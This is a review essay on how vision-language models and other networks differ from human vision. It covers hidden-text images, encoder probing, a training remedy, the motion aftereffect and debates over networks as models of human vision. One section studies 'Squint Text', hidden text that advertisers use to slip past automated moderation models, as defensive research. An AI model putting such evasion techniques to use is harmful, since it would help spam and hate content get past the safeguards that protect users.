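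Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden words or objects in full-size images. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the scores to between 91% and 100%.

Three later studies repeated the test, but their scores with shrunken images were much lower: *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026). The table compares results for hidden text only.

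| Study and model | Scripts | Full size | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | Latin and others | 1.8% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Latin only | 3.6% | 28.6–57.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Latin and others | 5.4% | 19.6–33.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Latin and others | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| Chen and Soydaner, Qwen2-VL-2B | Latin and others | 5.4% | 5.4% |

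The size of the shrunken image explains part of the gap. In Liu and colleagues' test, the score was 28.6% at a width of 32 pixels, 57.1% at 85 and 46.4% at 128. Li and colleagues give a range of sizes. If they counted a word as read whenever any size worked, their score would be higher than at any one size.

The choice of scripts probably matters too. Half of HC-Bench's hidden words are in Chinese or other non-Latin scripts, which Liu and colleagues left out. A model that read half of the Latin words and none of the others would score 25%, within the range Peng and colleagues found for Gemini.

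The wording of the question matters less. When Liu and colleagues tried both their own question and Li and colleagues' question, the scores for shrunken images differed by at most 7.2 percentage points.

Differences in scoring can explain some of the gap for objects but not for text. Li and colleagues had people judge the answers and accepted a general category for objects, such as "face" for a particular person's face. Liu and colleagues scored answers automatically and often required the specific name, and their best score for objects was 30.4%. For text, Li and colleagues also required the exact word.

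The remaining possible explanation is that Li and colleagues gave the models hints, while Liu and colleagues did not. When a model failed the direct question, Li and colleagues asked a second one that contained the answer, such as whether "POLO" was in the image. They don't make clear whether the scores for shrunken images include answers to these hints. The hints helped little at full size, so the models weren't agreeing with every suggestion. But a faint word is much easier to confirm than to name, so the hints could have raised the scores for shrunken images if they were counted.

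Human performance is another reason to doubt the scores of 91% to 100%. Two readers in Peng and colleagues' study could squint as much as they liked, but on average they recovered only 35.7% of HC-Bench's hidden text. The sample is very small, but it would be surprising if ordinary models could read nearly all of these words unaided.

### People change their view

*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, IlluChar, which hides digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes or in noise such as stripes or dots. Six models read 87.5% to 97.7% of the characters on a plain white background, but only 1.2% to 28.5% of those in noise and 3.3% to 5.2% of those in scenes. Ten people read at least 99% of both kinds of hidden character, partly because the researchers had removed images in which the character was unrecognisable.

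The models generally found large characters harder to read than small ones. In noise, GLM-4.5V read 75.7% of the small characters but only 1.3% of the large ones. A large character has broader areas of light and dark and more distracting detail inside each stroke.

All ten people squinted or moved back without being told to. When each image appeared for only one second, which left little time for this, their accuracy dropped to 60%. Much of the human advantage therefore comes from changing the view, which a model can't do if it receives one fixed image. But changing the view doesn't explain the whole advantage, because 60% is still far better than the models managed.

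Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to imagine squinting barely changed its accuracy on scenes, which went from 3.8% to 3.9%. Giving it the original image with three copies, each blurred and shrunk by a different amount, raised its accuracy across all hidden characters from 13.0% to 84.0%. It needed several copies because no single amount of blur suited every character. With the original and only the most blurred copy, it read 76.1% of large characters and 47.0% of small ones. With the original and only the least blurred copy, it read 15.1% of large characters and 88.0% of small ones. Other models gained less from the extra copies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 41.9% on scenes.

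### Hidden advertisements

Peng and colleagues studied what they call Squint Text, hidden text that people use to get around content moderation. Their 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, conceal web addresses, contact details and slogans.

Their scale gives partial credit. They count the single-character changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct text, divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Reading "SUMMER" as "SIMMER" takes one change in six letters, so it scores 0.83, or 83 out of 100. An answer that is more than half wrong scores zero. People averaged 98.6 out of 100.

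| Model | Original image | One-eighth size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

These scores probably overstate how often models miss hidden text in general. The images come from a working moderation system whose reviewing model had reported no text in them, and Peng and colleagues describe them as "deployment-derived failures". They don't report how many images with hidden text the system read correctly. Advertisers also presumably keep using the disguises that get through. The human score is biased upward because people wrote the correct transcriptions, so text that nobody could read would not count against them.

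Selection can't be the main reason models fail, though. Tu and colleagues didn't limit their scenes to ones that a particular model had misread, and models still read only about 5% or less of the characters in them.

The models' ranking is also less informative than it looks, because nearly all the images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. Claude Opus 5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both scored 33.5 on the Latin letters alone, but Claude scored 14.3 on the Chinese characters and Qwen scored 24.3.

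GPT-6 Astra's score is low partly because it often didn't attempt a transcription. It scored zero on 947 of the original images, and 561 of those responses were statements that it couldn't read the text or view the image. It gave 750 such responses to the 40-by-40-pixel images. Claude Opus 5 scored zero on 744 of the original images, and 437 of those responses were empty. A model that reports text only when it has strong evidence can score badly even if it has some evidence of what the text is, so GPT's scores are a poor measure of what it can see. All three commercial models also transcribed roughly 30% of the original images incorrectly and got no credit for them.

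### What the model registers

A vision-language model may miss text because the image contains too little information, because the part of the model that processes images (the vision encoder) loses that information, or because the language part fails to use what the encoder provides. The first explanation is unlikely here because people can read the text. To distinguish between the other two, Peng and colleagues examined the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B.

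Researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. One probe had to distinguish 500 generated images with hidden text from 500 matched images without it. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the layer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks images with text above those without. The images without text came from the same generation process, with an all-black picture in place of the word, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting traces of that process.

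Identifying the characters was much harder. The average AUROC was at most 0.72 across ten Chinese characters and at most 0.61 across ten Latin letters. These probes averaged the encoder's activity over the whole image, which could obscure the signal from a small character. When a probe used only the patches covered by the Chinese characters' strokes, its AUROC rose to 0.77. Even this figure may overstate how well the encoder distinguishes characters, because the selected patches follow the character's shape and could reveal its identity.

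Peng and colleagues then changed the images to find out what was interfering. The encoder passes an image to the language part as a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers describing one area. Shrinking an image removes fine detail and reduces the number of tokens, so either change could explain why shrinking helps.

| Change to the image | Visual tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 400 | 26.4 |
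| Blur | about 400 | 39.3 |
| Fewer tokens | 64 | 29.2 |
| Fewer tokens and stronger blur | 64 | 67.0 |

Blur helped at both token counts, which is good evidence that fine detail interferes with reading. Reducing the tokens without the extra blur added less than 3 points. Doing both added over 40, much more than the separate gains would suggest, but the blur was also stronger in that case, so we can't tell how much the token count contributes. Increasing contrast without removing detail lowered the score slightly, to 25.9. This may be why Li and colleagues had little success imitating squinting by changing brightness and contrast.

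Giving the unchanged model the original image together with a one-eighth-size copy raised its score from 26.5 to 59.0. The copy adds no information, so the model can process what is in the original when it also receives it at a smaller size.

The model often reports no hidden text even though its encoder clearly distinguishes images that have some, so it seems to have information about the presence of text that it doesn't use. But the encoder seems to represent the characters themselves less well. When Peng and colleagues trained only the language part to read hidden text, the score rose to just 29.3, while training only the vision encoder raised it to 71.1. If the encoder had already represented the characters in a usable form, training the language part should have helped much more.

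### Training a model to read without squinting

Peng and colleagues' remedy uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it receives extra help during training:

1. The student sees only the original image and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the original, a one-eighth-size copy and the correct text.
3. At every step of the student's answer, both copies assign a probability to each possible next token (a character or piece of text).
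4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If the student's probabilities are P, the teacher's are Q and their average is M, the difference to minimise at each step is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible tokens. It is zero when the two copies agree completely. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone. For a blurry 8, they might show that 6 is a plausible alternative and X is not.

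After training, the student needs only the original image. The table compares the student with the untrained model and with one given ordinary training on the correct answers. The last three columns show results on standard tests of diagrams, documents and text recognition.

| | Hidden text | AI2D (diagrams) | DocVQA (documents) | OCRBench (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
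| With a small copy, no training | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Ordinary training | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Student–teacher training | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

The student lost 1.3 points on diagrams, 3 on documents and 46 on text recognition. These losses are far smaller than the one ordinary training caused in document reading.

The teacher needed both the correct text and the small copy. Students scored 41.8 when their teacher had only the text and 54.7 when it had only the small copy. Peng and colleagues also looked at 123 cases in which the untrained student was about to report no text. A teacher with only the correct text still favoured the empty answer in 106 of them, while a teacher with both did so in 5.

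Training also changed what the encoder detects. The AUROC for identifying Chinese characters rose from 0.72 to 0.98, and for Latin letters from 0.61 to 0.78. The trained model read 44.6% of HC-Bench's hidden text at full size, compared with 1.8% before training and 35.7% for the two human readers.

The method doesn't work on every model. InternVL 3.5-8B improved from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B improved only from 6.9 to 12.5, compared with 48.1 after ordinary training. Ministral's teacher often failed to use the correct text it was given as a hint. When asked to transcribe one image, it described a book instead of giving the name in the hint.

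All the images in the main test contain hidden text, so the score of 88.6 doesn't measure whether the trained model reports text where there is none. The training set included 1,267 examples without text to discourage such false positives.

### Finding hidden pictures without false alarms

Chen and Soydaner search for hidden hate symbols and slurs by comparing an image with a library of known ones. Their system makes seven versions of each image, including a blurred one, one that emphasises edges and several that separate light areas from dark. It makes the same versions of every symbol in the library, and CLIP measures how similar each pair is. The match between an image and a symbol is proportional to

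α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₇s₇,

where s₁ to s₇ are the similarities and α₁ to α₇ are weights that add up to 1. A small network chooses the weights for each image. If the original version has a similarity of 0.2 and the blurred one 0.8, and the others have no weight, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.74, while equal weights give only 0.5.

A separate part of the system decides whether the image is hateful. It caught 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. The two rates average 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a version that used only the original image. But the system depends on its library, and it performed worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. The harmless images all contained hidden digits, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on ordinary photographs.

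Using several versions of an image also makes it easy to score a model generously. On HC-Bench, Chen and Soydaner asked a vision-language model about seven versions of each image and counted the image as correct if any answer was right, for a score of 98.2%. Someone using this method in practice would need to already know which answer was right. Liu and colleagues instead took the most common of the seven answers, with a different model and their own filter settings, and got at most 21.4% for text and 8.9% for objects.

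Liu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the black-and-white picture that had guided the image generator, then showed the reconstruction to a vision-language model. On their own set of images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 60.2% of hidden shapes with the reconstruction, up from 6.3% without it. Accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher on hidden words than on anagrams of the same letters, so some of the reading may come from guessing likely words. Adversarial changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value cut the network's success on the faintest shapes from 43.3% to 9.0%.

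They also measured false alarms by telling the model that each image hid an animal or object, but allowing it to answer "none". With images shrunk to a width of 40 pixels, the model named only 0.7% of the faintest hidden shapes, but reported a hidden object in 10.5% of ordinary photographs. With the reconstructions, it named 36.3% of the shapes and raised false alarms on 5.3% of the photographs. People might miss many of the faintest shapes too, because their strength of 1.0 is below the level at which Li and colleagues found that people could see anything.

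## Do unlike errors show that a network has learned the wrong solution?

Unlike errors show that a network works differently from human vision, but they don't show by themselves that its solution is wrong. A network is adequate for a task if its answers are good enough, and adequate as a model of human vision if it succeeds and fails where people do, ideally for the same reasons. It can meet either standard without the other, and much of the disagreement about unlike errors comes from confusing the two.

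### Right about the object, wrong about the observer

After people watch something drift to the right for a while, a still object looks slightly further left than it is. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues used this illusion, a form of the motion aftereffect, to compare people, monkeys and networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object* (2026). The team works at York University in Toronto and published the study in *Current Biology*, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

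In the human experiment, 22 people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with further three-second exposures later. They then saw an object, such as a bear or a car, for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted on average 0.20° to the left after rightward motion and 0.13° to the right after leftward motion. A shift of 0.20° is about 2 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres. Vertical estimates didn't change.

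The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They trained a decoder to estimate an object's position from the cells' responses, then applied the same decoder to responses recorded after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The estimates shifted 0.71° to the left after rightward motion. After leftward motion they shifted only 0.14° to the right, which could easily be chance. The monkeys didn't report what they saw, so this is evidence about their cells rather than their judgements.

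VGG-16 encodes position well. Horizontal positions decoded from its features had a correlation of 0.84 with the true positions, compared with about 0.60 for the macaque cells. But the network's estimates don't shift with the stripes. A robot that has to pick up the object would therefore get the right position from VGG-16 but not from a person's click, and VGG-16 fails as a model of where people see the object.

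An ordinary image network was certain to fail this test because it has no memory, so the same image always produces the same output. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore also tested networks that could have shown the illusion. They added fatigue to several image networks by making each unit's response fade during the stripes at rates measured in macaque cells. They also tested SlowFast, which processes video, and ConvRNN, which has feedback connections. The table shows the estimated position after leftward motion minus the estimate after rightward motion, so a positive number means a shift in the same direction as in humans.

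| Observer | Shift |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque cells | 0.84° |
| VGG-16 with fatigue | 0.0006° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |

SlowFast's shift is about five standard errors from zero, so it probably isn't due to chance, but only about a seventeenth of the human shift. Fatigue made the networks' position estimates less consistent without producing the illusion.

In a separate test, the researchers calculated how adaptation had changed the macaque cells' responses and imposed a similar change on the networks' features. The networks' estimates then shifted as people's do. Their features can evidently represent the illusion, but the imposed change was derived from cells that already had the illusion, so the test doesn't explain how a network could develop it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suspect that networks need interacting units for motion and shape whose responses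 depend on recent history.

### Can a good prediction score hide a different mechanism?

The York experiment changed only the motion that came before the picture and checked whether each system responded as people do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that researchers should judge networks mainly by controlled experiments like this. They think researchers too often show people and networks a varied set of photographs and favor whichever network best predicts the human responses or brain activity. A network can predict these well and still work differently, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has a different mechanism.

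Their most striking evidence comes from networks that learned a shortcut. Some of the same researchers added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph. The patch's position revealed the category, and the network learned to use it. The researchers then compared the network with macaque cells by representational similarity analysis, the method Gupta and Dobs used for illusory faces. For some placements of the patches, the network matched the cells as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

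This can happen because the method compares only patterns of similarity. Suppose the cells respond alike to cars and planes but differently to fruit. If the car and plane patches are close together and the fruit patch is far away, a network that registers only a patch's position can show the same pattern without representing cars.

The researchers placed the patches deliberately to produce a match, and ordinary photographs have none. But ordinary photographs create a similar problem because shape and texture go together in them. Loke and colleagues found that networks predict brain recordings largely through texture, which suggests that the problem matters in practice.

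Bowers and colleagues also doubt the rankings on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. At the time of their critique, its score for the inferior temporal cortex used data from only three monkeys. Networks also ranked quite differently on its two sets of recordings from the primary visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.42. One network was in the top 10 on one set and outside the top 110 on the other.

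They conclude that networks explain "almost no results from psychological research". That was already a strong claim, and it now holds up less well than their criticism of the method. SigLIP and DINOv2 do well on the visual anagrams, a controlled test of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. However, none of the more than 200 networks in Kato and He's study reproduced the human pattern across silhouettes, textures and crowded images, so success on one controlled test is weak evidence of success on another.

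### The replies

In one of the replies published with the article, Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that the failures are specific to particular networks, and that researchers could find them only because networks can process any image and so make predictions that can turn out wrong. They also called networks the best current models because no rival recognises objects in natural scenes nearly as well. They thought it more useful to ask which theory fails least, since every theory has known failures.

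Bowers and colleagues answered that a model of vision doesn't have to handle photographs. JIM, a model from 1992, recognises simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between them. It explains why people are sensitive to the arrangement of parts, but it can't get a meaningful score on a leaderboard based on photographs. This is a fair objection to judging every model by one leaderboard, but it doesn't make JIM a better account of how people recognise a real dog in a garden, because JIM can't recognise one.

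Other respondents blamed the training. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agreed that networks often miss known constraints on human perception. They recommended training on tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions, instead of discarding deep learning. Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed discarding it and had listed improving standard networks among four approaches worth pursuing.

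The neuroscientist Moshe Gur went further than Bowers and colleagues and called the gap unbridgeable. Gur argued that a network can at best produce a label, while a person sees the whole object and its details at once. As evidence, Gur noted that people can recognise a turtle made of tiny dots after about 50 milliseconds, which Gur considers too fast for the brain to assemble it in stages. The argument about labels applies to classifiers but not to image generators, which have to produce both the whole and the details. Examples of what current classifiers lack don't prove Gur's claim that no computational system could ever see the whole and its details at once.

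Bowers and colleagues acknowledge some successes on controlled tests. In one test, networks that learned without labels reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels did not. This experiment distinguished between two explanations of a human error, which an overall prediction score could not have done.

### Useful tools, but not yet adequate models

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, take a position between these two camps. They distinguish a tool, which helps scientists do something else, from a model, which expresses a theory of the thing under study. Networks that track animals in videos are excellent tools whether or not they see as people do. A model of human vision should predict and help explain people's responses, including their errors on individual images.

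Wichmann and Geirhos found that networks had improved at prediction but still fell short. In the 2021 comparison of 52 networks, those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on distorted pictures. But even the best network's error consistency with people was only about half of that between people. In a test of viewpoint, networks that classified 70% to 80% of standard photographs correctly mostly fell below 20% on slightly unusual views of objects. The views came from a search for ones that networks find hard, so the figure isn't typical of unusual views in general.

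Networks did worse on explanation. Their designers know exactly what each unit computes, but it is hard to understand how millions of connections act together, and Wichmann and Geirhos judged the available methods, including feature visualisation, too immature to help much. They concluded that networks are "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They also called any such verdict a snapshot in time, and theirs predates most of the networks that do well on anagrams and fragmented outlines.

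Wichmann and Geirhos count adversarial examples among the deepest differences. Changing each pixel value by at most 1% can make a standard network classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. They conjecture that no change that small could do the same to a person. Experiments on people so far are compatible with this. In Veerabadran and colleagues' study, changes of about this size barely affected people's choices. Gaziv and colleagues got most of their participants to report another animal, but they used much larger changes.

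### Did people and networks take the same test?

Researchers need to rule out more ordinary causes before treating an error as evidence of a different solution. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines should separate competence, which is what a system knows or can compute, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion with particular eyes, time limits and response options. Psychologists already make this distinction for infants and animals. For example, a baby who reaches for the wrong box may know where the toy is but be unable to control the reach.

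Firestone proposes giving people and networks the same limits where possible, or else a task suited to each. Elsayed and colleagues matched the limits by blurring their networks' input to imitate the eye, and Zhou and Firestone did so by making people choose from a network's labels.

In Lonnqvist and colleagues' tests with fragmented outlines, a new output layer closed more than 40% of the gap between networks and people when all the fragments were present. That part of the gap therefore came from how the networks had to answer. The rest is better evidence of a difference in competence, although more suitable training might reduce it too.

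The distinction can also be misused to excuse any failure by blaming an untested limit. Researchers should test such an explanation by removing the limit and checking whether the error disappears. Shrinking the image often helps models a great deal with hidden text. In the York illusion, SlowFast and ConvRNN had access to earlier input but still showed almost no shift, so that access alone isn't enough to produce one.

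### Patterns that people can't see

An error by human standards might also reflect something real that people miss. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this possibility in 2020, in response to the finding that networks can learn from non-robust features. Buckner compares some of these features to lens flare in a photograph. The streaks aren't objects in the scene, but they come from a lawful interaction between the light and the camera, so someone who understands them can work out where the sun is. A network's strange features could likewise be informative to people who know how they arise, even if they mislead others.

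Buckner also points to protein folding, where networks make accurate predictions from patterns too complex for people to follow. Scientists don't reject these predictions just because a person couldn't have made them, and by the task standard it would be foolish to do so.

But a pattern can predict the labels in a test set without being a discovery. The pixel patches in Bowers and colleagues' example predicted the labels of new images from the same set, though they have nothing to do with cars or fruit. A better test is whether the pattern still works with a different camera, in another country or after someone removes a suspected giveaway. If it fails, the network has learned a shortcut in the data. If it still works, people have less reason to call the network's solution wrong, even if they can't see the pattern. This defence doesn't apply to Nakkiran's perturbations, because they exploited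 the quirks of one network and another network learned almost nothing from them.

### Does better accuracy bring more human-like errors?

In 2022 Fel and colleagues compared the parts of photographs that people and 84 networks relied on to recognise objects, and found that the more accurate networks relied on less human-like parts. Linsley and Serre, who worked on that study, said in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), their reply to Bowers and colleagues, that the mismatch was worsening as networks grew larger and more accurate. This suggests there is more than one good way to see, since networks would otherwise become more human-like as they improved.

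This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 comparison, in which networks trained on the most data made the most human-like errors, because the two studies measured different things. A network can fail on the same photographs as people and still rely on different parts of a photograph than people do when it answers correctly.

Depth estimation allows a cleaner test, because instruments can measure the true distance to every point. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) collected distance judgments from about 3,000 people at 16 points in each of 1,306 photographs of streets and rooms, and compared them with estimates from 69 networks. For each photograph, they rescaled the estimates to fit the true distances as well as possible, then calculated how closely each network's remaining errors correlated with people's. A network scored well if it placed the same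 points too near or too far as people did.

People's errors were very consistent. The averages from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.89 for streets and 0.92 for rooms, even with the true distances held constant. Most networks had positive but much lower correlations with people, so training for physical accuracy alone can produce some human-like errors. But the most human-like networks were only moderately accurate. The most accurate ones resembled each other more than they resembled people, despite their different designs.

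Some divergence from people is unavoidable for the most accurate networks, because people's distance judgements are systematically off and a perfect network could not share their errors. In naming everyday objects, by contrast, people are usually right, so a network can become more human-like just by becoming more accurate. Rescaling removes any uniform tendency to see distant things as too near, one of the best-known human biases, so the scores measure only the finer pattern of errors.

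A network's similarity to people on images of streets also poorly predicted its similarity on images of rooms, with a correlation of 0.28. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the images. They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks and pictures, and asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked.

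With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted people's rankings significantly better than another. The researchers then searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed, as Golan and colleagues had done with controversial stimuli, and on these some networks predicted the rankings better than others. The two worst had been trained on computer-generated faces, one to identify them and the other to reconstruct them. Training on the same kind of face as the test used therefore did little to make these networks respond like people. A network trained to recognise only ImageNet's object categories, not faces, did better than both.

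When the heads were turned, the two networks that matched people best were one that inferred the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind each face, and one that had learned to reconstruct photographs of real faces. On random photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify real people matched them better than the other five did. Training on real photographs generally helped, but no single training task produced the most human-like network for every kind of face. It is therefore risky to choose a network as a model of face perception based on one set of test faces.

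Being robust and being human-like can also go together, as they did in the predictive world models that Kar tested on moving objects.

### What networks gain and lose by becoming more human-like

A network can be trained to see more like people without becoming worse at its task. Fel and colleagues penalized networks for relying on different parts of a photograph than people do, and the networks became both more human-like and more accurate. The penalty probably helped by steering them away from backgrounds and other shortcuts.

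Other methods have had drawbacks. Adversarial training makes a network's perturbations meaningful to people but lowers its accuracy on normal photographs. Yakubovskaya and colleagues added fatigue, which made position estimates less consistent without making them more human-like in the way that mattered, so copying one property of brain cells doesn't guarantee the behaviour that goes with it.

Researchers can also train a network on human errors. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, describe CNNs trained to match people's judgements of classic illusions. The networks came close, and in some cases their illusions were stronger than people's. Such a network could be a useful model of human judgements, but its training would make it less accurate at judging the true length of a line.

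Yang and colleagues argue that some illusions are worth keeping. People see exaggerated contrast where a light area meets a dark one, an effect called Mach bands, and this can help radiologists notice the faint edge of a lesion. However, the benefit comes from the enhanced edge, and software can enhance edges while keeping the original brightness values, so it doesn't need to reproduce the error in perceived brightness.

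Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that the motion aftereffect may likewise be a sign of how the brain keeps perception stable in a changing world. Their experiment didn't test whether the aftereffect gives people or monkeys any advantage. Neuroscience News says that AI must learn such history-dependent processing to work safely alongside people, but the study measured neither safety nor cooperation.

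Human errors are clearly the right target when the job is to predict what people will see. A designer may want to know whether people will see an angry face in a kettle, and a moderator has to find the hidden words that readers will notice. A face detector that ignores the kettle can't help the designer, but it would be better for counting people in a kitchen. One system could do both jobs if it reported separately what is there and what people will see. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already did something like this in Watanabe's experiment, when it reported that one line looked longer and that the two were equal in length.
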